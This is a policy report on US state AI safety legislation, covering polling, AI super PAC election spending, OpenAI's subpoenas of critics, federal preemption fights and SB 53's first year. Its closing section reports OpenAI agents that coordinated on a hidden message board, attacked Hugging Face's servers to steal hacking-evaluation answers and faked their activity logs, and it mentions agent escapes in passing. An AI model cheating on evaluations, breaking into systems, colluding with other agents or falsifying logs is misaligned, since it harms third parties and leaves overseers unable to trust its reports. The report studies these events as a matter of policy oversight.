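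Both sides of the debate over federal preemption have polls in their favor. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), based on a survey the child-safety group ran with the firm Echelon Insights, found 59 percent against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Toscano and Bailey's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, reported similar results. But TechNet's *New Poll* (2025), which the trade association conducted with Morning Consult, found that 76 percent of voters preferred a single national policy.

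These findings can be compatible, because a voter can want one national law and still object to blocking state laws before Congress has passed one. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73 percent wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. The 2024 California polls differed in a similar way. The Chamber's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51 percent to 25. A month later, Colson and Ball asked whether California should lead "if Congress remains inactive," and respondents favored state action by 47 percent to 34.

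Developers have begun to commission favorable polls too. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported that Anthropic sponsored a Massachusetts poll in which 75 percent of voters supported a bill requiring safety frameworks and outside audits. This poll warrants the same caution as the nonprofits' polls because its sponsor wanted a particular answer.

### What have independent pollsters found?

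Pollsters with no stake in these bills have also found large majorities for regulation. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development," and 9 percent were opposed. Because the question mentions a drawback, this result is more convincing than the survey's finding that 91 percent consider guardrails important.

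*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The poll used a panel that NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruits at random, so it depends less on volunteers than a typical web panel does.

Opposing arguments don't seem to eliminate this support. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland research center CISSM, found respondents receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored five regulatory proposals before Congress. Gallup also found that Americans would rather keep safety and security rules than develop AI faster.

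Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent of adults wanted companies to disclose safety test results, and the same share wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Laws in California and New York partly require this disclosure but do not require the review. The survey also found that 43 percent thought industry-drafted rules were meant mainly to benefit companies, while 9 percent thought they were meant mainly to protect the public.

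There is less agreement about who should regulate AI. Voters in a Fox News poll were split on this question, even though eight in ten favored a careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). When Navigator Research let people pick three regulators they trusted, 48 percent included independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent AI companies (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

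These surveys support the advocates' general claim that most people want binding safety rules. They can't confirm the exact figures for SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, because their questions were broader and the polling was mostly nationwide and one or two years later. Opinion has also shifted, with support for more regulation rising from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026 in surveys by Navigator, a progressive polling project.

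### How much do voters care?

Support for AI regulation does not necessarily change how people vote. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 poll, 38 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported SB 1047, and 16 percent said less likely. The largest group, 47 percent, said it would make no difference. Shelter reported a much stronger result for the RAISE Act: 64 percent were more likely to support a candidate who backed it, and 4 percent were less likely. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

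Such questions exaggerate an issue's importance because they mention only that issue, so rankings are more realistic. In December 2025, the month Governor Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, only 7 percent of Navigator's respondents put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress. That share tripled to 21 percent by October 2026, about level with crime and taxes, but 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, likewise found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

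Voters also have no obvious party to reward on AI. In Labow's poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Voters in Quinnipiac's poll preferred Democrats by 42 percent to 29, but interviewers apparently recorded "no difference" only when someone volunteered it. A question's wording can change which party appears to have the advantage on AI, even when the pollster is neutral.

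### Did the polls change any decisions?

Campaigners used the polls mainly to persuade politicians and answer opponents. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* called the AI Policy Institute's July results a "decisive public mandate" and described the institute's mission as using public sentiment to "pressure lawmakers to take action." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* answered the industry's objections with Binder's figure of 82 percent support. That figure came from a second question, asked after respondents had heard more about the bill's core provisions.

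After a floor vote on SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" and that tech workers were even more supportive than the public. The AI Policy Institute's July poll is only weak evidence for the claim about tech workers. Support was 64 percent among tech workers and 59 percent overall, a difference smaller than the poll's 5.2-point margin of error.

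The Chamber got its poll into Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes in August, but Politico also mentioned polling that contradicted it. Fortune (2024) cited the YouGov poll in its report on the veto. The favorable polls thus made it harder for opponents to present SB 1047 as unpopular.

Officials gave other reasons for their decisions. California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of Newsom's working group. Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 doesn't mention polls. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) referred to "helping build public trust." This is a concern about public opinion, not evidence that a survey persuaded him. No legislator appears to have publicly credited a poll for a vote.

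The timing of the votes gives little support to Astral Codex Ten's suggestion that favorable polls and endorsements helped SB 1047 through the legislature. The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 on May 21, 2024, while Binder's interviews were still under way, and approved the final version 29–9 after a summer of favorable polls. Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division and limited fines imposed before any harm had occurred, ten days after the institute reported that voters opposed both changes.

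The governors' decisions are stronger evidence that the polls had little effect. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although 62 percent of voters in the joint poll supported it. Hochul replaced most of the RAISE Act although campaigners had sent her the 84 percent figure. Newsom could not run for governor again, but Hochul faced reelection within a year. She may have judged that few voters would notice the difference between a strong safety law and a weaker one. The polls did not ask people to choose between the two.

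Astral Codex Ten attributed the veto to wealthy opponents close to Newsom, including the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help the governor survive the 2021 recall election. The donation doesn't prove that Conway changed Newsom's mind. But a few people who care intensely about a bill and can reach the governor may well have more influence than millions who mildly favor it.

This could change if voters keep moving AI up their list of priorities. Both governors called for stricter rules in September 2026, when the share of Navigator's respondents who put AI in their top five had risen from 11 to 16 percent in a month. But the governors may have been reacting to the recent escapes of AI agents, which could also have alarmed voters.

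## What happened when the fight moved to elections, subpoenas and Congress?

By December 2026, companies and investors who wanted lighter regulation had spent tens of millions of dollars on elections and repeatedly asked Congress to override state AI laws. Neither effort had overturned a frontier safety law. The nonprofits helped prevent that, but they relied heavily on child-safety groups, unions and state officials, and, in the elections, on a group that Anthropic helped fund.

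### Who paid for the election campaigns?

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had campaigned against SB 1047, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

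Meta set up its own political committees to spend on state races, where legislators who write AI bills run for office. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company had set aside $65 million for these committees, including one that works only in California.

The main group on the other side is Public First Action, a nonprofit founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It has one super PAC for each party and a bipartisan one. By June 30, 2026, it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed the surge to anger at super PAC attacks on candidates who favor regulation. In July, it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog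 Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the group could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. Anthropic had not mentioned this limit in February, when Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the money as support for a group backing congressional candidates.

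The limit matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the Public First network. Still, most of the money Public First Action reported in June came from donors other than Anthropic. Some OpenAI employees also disagreed with Brockman, and *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that their political donations favored Anthropic's camp.

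### Did the industry defeat Alex Bores?

Assembly Member Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Super PACs tied to OpenAI's investors claimed in an early ad that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules," according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026). Leading the Future said it supported regulating AI but wanted Congress to take the lead. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported Bores's warning that such spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating the industry.

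Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores, but his supporters spent more. Stan puts Public First's spending on him at about $15 million. AIChief cites an estimate from the newsletter Transformer that the super PACs supporting him spent $19.4 million in total, which was more than his own campaign had spent. By Sledge's figures, the two networks spent 42 percent of their money for all the year's primaries on this race.

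Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but the result is weak evidence that voters punished him for the RAISE Act. Lasher had cosponsored the act, according to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), and he also campaigned on AI safety. Observers had expected Lasher to win (Fortune, 2026). The attacks may have reduced Bores's vote, but the winner held similar views on AI, so the industry gained little in Congress from its spending.

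A super PAC can also gain by frightening other legislators. An expert quoted by Fortune said that such spending is partly a way of "sending a signal to other politicians," and an $8 million campaign against one state legislator is a strong signal. Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both claims may be true, though Bores had reason to find something good in his defeat.

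There is little sign that the attacks deterred legislators. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously while the campaign against Bores was under way, and California legislators introduced much stricter bills six months after he lost. But nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce, and legislators in close races would be the most exposed to such a threat.

### How did Scott Wiener win?

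State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in November. He defeated Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, so his victory shows that an author of AI bills can win even when a powerful critic of one of them endorses his opponent.

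It doesn't show that those bills won Wiener the seat. Chan also wanted to rein in AI, though she disagreed with him about how (Pho, 2026, *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*). Wiener had a $3 million fundraising lead in mid-October, although Chan had outraised him since July (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant*). Public First Action had also reportedly just put another $3 million toward supporting him (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*).

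*Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chan questioned Wiener's independence at an October debate because of this support. Her concern was reasonable, since a group with $40 million from Anthropic was helping to elect the legislator who wrote a law regulating Anthropic. But Wiener had written both bills before Public First Action existed, and he had refused some of Anthropic's requests in 2024, so the money can't explain his earlier positions. It could influence his votes in Congress.

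### What did the November results show?

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to a count that Stan cites. The table lists some of the contested races. The lower figure for South Carolina comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the higher one comes from Stan.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
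| New York House primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
| San Francisco House seat | At least $3 million for Scott Wiener, reportedly (Public First Action) | Wiener won |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham (Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Colorado, District 8 | $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |
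| Alabama, District 2 | $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in the primary (Public First) | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina, District 1 | $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in the primary (Leading the Future); $612,000 against her in November (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout lost in November |

White describes the Guardrails Alliance as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation. It spent more on the North Carolina race than Leading the Future did, though the two groups spent at different stages.

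*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including Public First's candidate in Alabama. Party therefore explains many of these results better than AI policy does. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but someone who objects to a data center nearby doesn't necessarily care about safety frameworks.

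Leading the Future mostly avoided races that could have tested its strength. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Backing candidates in safe seats can buy access and raise a group's win rate, but it doesn't add allies to Congress. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, more than eight times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2024.

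### Why did OpenAI subpoena its critics?

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, a sheriff's deputy served Encode's Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. In October, after Newsom had signed the bill, Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its defense against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that its support for Musk raised legitimate questions. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics.

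At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. Tyler Johnston, who runs the small watchdog group The Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked him to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring. He said he would gladly have answered a question about whether Musk funded him.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about its funding, because a company sued by a rival may want to know who is paying the rival's supporters. That reason doesn't justify asking for Calvin's messages with legislators. Those messages, which the public has no right to see, could have shown OpenAI how the sponsors were negotiating a bill that would regulate it. The requests were too broad for the purpose OpenAI gave, whether or not the company meant to frighten anyone.

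Calvin said Encode objected and did not hand over the messages, and that OpenAI didn't pursue the matter. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized his employer, writing that "this doesn't seem great." The subpoena didn't stop SB 53, and Encode went on to sponsor both of California's December 2026 bills. But even when a subpoena produces nothing, a small group loses time and has to pay legal fees. Johnston said being subpoenaed had also left The Midas Project unable to get insurance.

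### How did the first federal moratorium fail?

Federal preemption threatened the nonprofits more than any election or subpoena, because one act of Congress could override every state's AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban to pressure states through federal broadband money. The ban included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

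Encode campaigned against the moratorium, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by Brad Carson, who later co-founded Public First Action. Unions, musicians and child-safety groups also opposed it. Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups warned that it would block laws protecting children. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it.

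The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz that exempted such laws, then abandoned it because she decided the exemptions were too weak. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it, so fewer senators had opposed the idea from the start than the margin suggests.

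Blackburn was concerned about children and musicians, not biological weapons or loss of control. The frontier safety groups helped organize the opposition and keep it informed, but they probably could not have won a Senate vote on catastrophic risk alone. They won because Cruz's proposal also threatened so many other people's laws.

### What did the executive order do?

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December. On December 11, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money.

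An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one depended on lawsuits, funding and a later act of Congress. The order criticized Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name. It also called for a national law that would leave state child-safety rules in place, but it made no such exception for frontier safety laws. Exempting child-safety rules was a shrewd change because it gave child-safety groups less reason to defend the other state laws.

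The order failed to stop the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July. The order also can't have caused Hochul to insist on California's wording, because she had sent her draft to the legislature two days before Trump signed the order.

### Where did the developers stand?

Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times essay that June. In February 2026, the company opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). By July, it considered disclosure laws insufficient and wanted the government to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

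In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had urged the Senate to pass the moratorium. OpenAI supported SB 315 in 2026, but its president, Greg Brockman, was funding a campaign to override state laws. Brockman donated personally, not on the company's behalf, but an Illinois legislator could reasonably have wondered which position OpenAI would defend in Washington.

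### What did Congress offer in 2026?

Unlike the moratorium, the 2026 proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. The first major bipartisan draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who released it on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

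Twice-yearly audits would be stricter than anything in California or New York, and more frequent than the audits in Illinois. But unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats immediately objected, and one safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." A three-year freeze would also last through several generations of models, and if the federal rules proved weak, states could do nothing until it ended.

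Senators discussed a stronger proposal in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

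| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in exchange | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws | None | Senate removed it |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Preemption, with no agreed text | None agreed | Leaders dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and threats to funding | None; calls for a national law | In force; state frontier laws still stand |
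| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on AI development laws | Audits twice a year | Not enacted |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | Duty of care; power to block releases | Not enacted |

Cruz negotiated the Senate draft with Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far it should go. One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, while Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. By September 14, nobody had published the draft.

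Some Democrats had their own plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and a separate framework on catastrophic risk from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The House draft addresses liability, which SB 53 had avoided.

### Would the Senate's offer be a good trade?

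The federal offer might be a good trade for the frontier safety groups. Its duty of care and power to block releases resemble parts of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and no state has enacted either. A well-funded federal agency could also test models in ways a state can't, as OpenAI has argued. The state laws may have helped produce this offer, since companies that want a single set of national rules now have to persuade Democrats to give up three existing laws.

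The main argument against the trade is that the groups would lose the ability to pass state laws, which account for most of their victories. A future administration could decline to use its power to block models, and no state could then step in. California's December bills would be at risk too. Whether the trade is worth making depends on details still unsettled in September, such as how broadly the bill would override state laws and how much power the government would have over releases.

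The groups' allies would face a different choice, because unions and child-safety groups mainly want rules on work, chatbots and children. A duty to prevent catastrophes would do little to make up for losing state laws on those subjects. If the final bill spared those laws, the allies would have less reason to fight it, and the coalition that defeated the moratorium could split. The frontier safety groups would then have to bargain with less help or rely more on Anthropic, which has asked for much the same federal powers and would itself be subject to them.

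None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. SB 53 remained in force, and New York's and Illinois's laws were due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Democratic control of Congress will make preemption without safeguards harder to pass, but Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict. A compromise like the Senate draft is therefore the most likely way for Congress to override the state laws.

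## Did the laws adopt rules that developers had already written for themselves?

The central duty in SB 53, to publish a safety framework, grew out of policies that developers had adopted voluntarily since 2023. Most of the law's other provisions came from federal officials, AI company employees, university researchers and older industries.

| Provision | Earlier source | What SB 53 kept |
|---|---|---|
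| Safety framework | Developers' policies from 2023, with advice from nonprofit evaluators | A duty to publish a framework and comply with it |
| Computing threshold | Federal executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations |
| Whistleblower protection | Early drafts of SB 1047, then the employees' letter of June 2024 | Protection for staff who handle critical safety risks |
| Incident reports | Cybersecurity rules, medicine, academic proposals | Reports in 15 days, mostly after someone is hurt |
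| Public computing | A Stanford proposal, by way of Wiener and Economic Security California Action | A plan for CalCompute |

### Safety frameworks

In a voluntary safety framework, a developer makes promises before it knows what its next model will be able to do. It says which dangerous abilities it will test for, sets a threshold for each, and lists the precautions it will take if a model crosses one (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

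Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, with advice from the evaluators now called METR, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI promised to publish frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs in early 2025.

These dates suggest that legislators did not simply copy the industry. Senator Wiener's outline bill, which asked developers for risk disclosures, appeared in the same month as Anthropic's policy, and the Alignment Research Center had advised both Wiener's office and Anthropic. When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, only two of the five companies that SB 53 would later cover had published a framework. By September 2025 all five had, and the legislature could fairly call publishing one an industry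 practice.

The bills' language also moved closer to the industry's. The September 2025 amendments replaced the word "protocols" with "frameworks," according to the California State Assembly analysis. The March 2024 text of SB 1047 referred developers to practices recognized by experts in academia or the nonprofit sector. SB 53 instead requires them to describe how they use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices," according to the bill summary reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

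In one respect, SB 53 requires less than the companies had already promised. In Seoul, they said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases resembled that promise, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill within months of making the promise. SB 53 has no such ban, and it holds a company to the Seoul promise only if the company chooses to write it into its framework.

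### The other provisions

The computing threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws use the same number. Developers' own policies mostly set thresholds by what a model can do, so on this point the states followed the federal government rather than the industry. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models.

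Employees did more than their employers to shape the whistleblower rules, mainly through the "right to warn" letter of June 2024. Its signers asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, which SB 53 requires of large developers. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels failed, but SB 53 protects only reports to the authorities or within the company.

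The late amendments narrowed the group of protected people so much that San Francisco Public Press titled its account *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Even specialists could miss the change. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide, *California's SB 53*, says the law protects contractors, though legislators had removed them from the protected group.

Incident reporting is much older than AI. SB 1047's 72-hour deadline matches those for data breaches in European privacy law and for cyberattacks in a 2022 US law on critical infrastructure, though no public document shows that the drafters copied either. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an April 2024 paper by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, proposed that developers share safety-critical information with government, other companies and outside experts. Thomas Woodside, later of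 Secure AI Project, was a co-author. Developers changed this idea more than they originated it, since the 15-day deadline in SB 53 is the one Anthropic had requested in 2024.

Public computing is the part of the laws that draws least on rules developers had already written, but SB 53's provision for it is modest. According to the California Legislature, the law sets up a consortium to design a framework for the CalCompute cluster, which is still far from building the cluster.

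### Why did the laws follow existing practice?

Supporters think the overlap is a strength. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey also values the laws for holding developers to their safety commitments. Voluntary promises need some legal backing because developers can change them. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

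SB 53 solves only part of that problem. A large developer may still weaken its framework because a competitor has weakened its own, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore makes it harder to drop a promise quietly or to break one while it is still in force.

Critics see the same overlap as a way for companies to choose their own regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety practices such as evaluations and alignment techniques can steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Applied to SB 53, their argument would be that developers set the form of the rules and the state then approved it. OpenAI's behavior fits this reading fairly well. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company endorsed the three states'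 shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it called "reverse federalism."

People also move between the companies, the researchers and the state. The Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose title repeats the motto of Governor Newsom's working group. By the time it appeared in November 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead that group, was at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the guide, was at OpenAI. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the guide, had joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53. This means that a fairly small circle of people wrote the advice, works for the companies and runs part of the law, though it doesn't show that anyone wrote a provision to please a future employer.

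The companies' conduct before 2025 weakens the capture argument. Companies that wanted the state to endorse their frameworks would have asked for a law requiring them, but none did until a stricter bill was under consideration. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom sought a way to satisfy California through its European and federal agreements, which would be a strange request if the company wanted SB 53 for its prestige. Opposition to SB 1047 is weaker evidence, because that bill contained much more than a framework requirement.

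A third explanation is that the sponsors settled for existing practice because it could pass. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a shift from liability toward transparency in state bills in California, New York and Michigan, and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047. This explanation fits the sponsors' own record, since Nathan Calvin had said that many people in AI safety wanted licensing or strict liability. It also fits what other safety groups said later. In November 2025, two months after Newsom signed SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that "mere transparency is insufficient," noting that several companies had that year reported higher biological risks from their models or found people using them for cyberattacks.

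### Did developers keep their promises in SB 53's first year?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic prepared for it by publishing a separate compliance framework in December 2025, while keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Much of the new framework described what the company already did. But the two documents also show a limit of turning promises into law, because a company can leave its most ambitious promises out of the one the state enforces.

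Within six weeks, the Midas Project, the small watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, made the first public accusation, saying OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied it. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 only required companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it." In September, the group also accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

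Before 2026, a watchdog that caught a company breaking its own safety policy could do little more than embarrass it. Now it can ask the attorney general to seek a fine, but no company appears to have paid one under SB 53. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny investigations, so it may have found no violation, lacked staff, or had a case under way.

There is also some evidence that companies lowered their standards. In July 2026, KQED cited a warning from the Future of Life Institute, which grades nine leading AI companies, that many were "quietly walking back safety commitments." The institute campaigns for stricter laws, and California's law may not cover some of the nine. Still, if the warning is right, the first six months of compulsory frameworks did not prevent the decline that the law's supporters had hoped to stop.

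### Why didn't the law require a report on the Hugging Face attack?

The largest test came that summer, when OpenAI was measuring how well its unreleased models could hack. About 1,200 of its agents found a hidden message board that they could use to coordinate, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the hacking evaluation. They also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that based its account on an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

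At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concluded that the attack probably fell below the thresholds in New York and Illinois too. It added that even a reportable incident would produce little more than a summary.

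The state's reading is open to question. Nobody was injured, so the attack didn't count as a reportable loss of control. But SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents that fake their logs may meet that definition. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. It is a matter of judgment whether the attack increased catastrophic risk enough to be covered, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office considers the answer unclear.

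The attack would probably have been reportable under SB 53's July 2025 text, before the September amendments narrowed what counts as a loss of control or a dangerous deception. The developers' voluntary frameworks did not cause this gap.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, against its user's wishes, if this increased the risk of a critical harm. New York's original RAISE Act had nearly the same wording, which Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticized as unclear. He was right, but the wording would have covered an event that the narrower laws missed. It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, since it exempted reasonable evaluation from its limits on using risky models.

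OpenAI largely controlled what the public could learn about the attack. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well the company's safeguards worked or how it had responded. An auditor with legal authority could have refused these terms. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan went further, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

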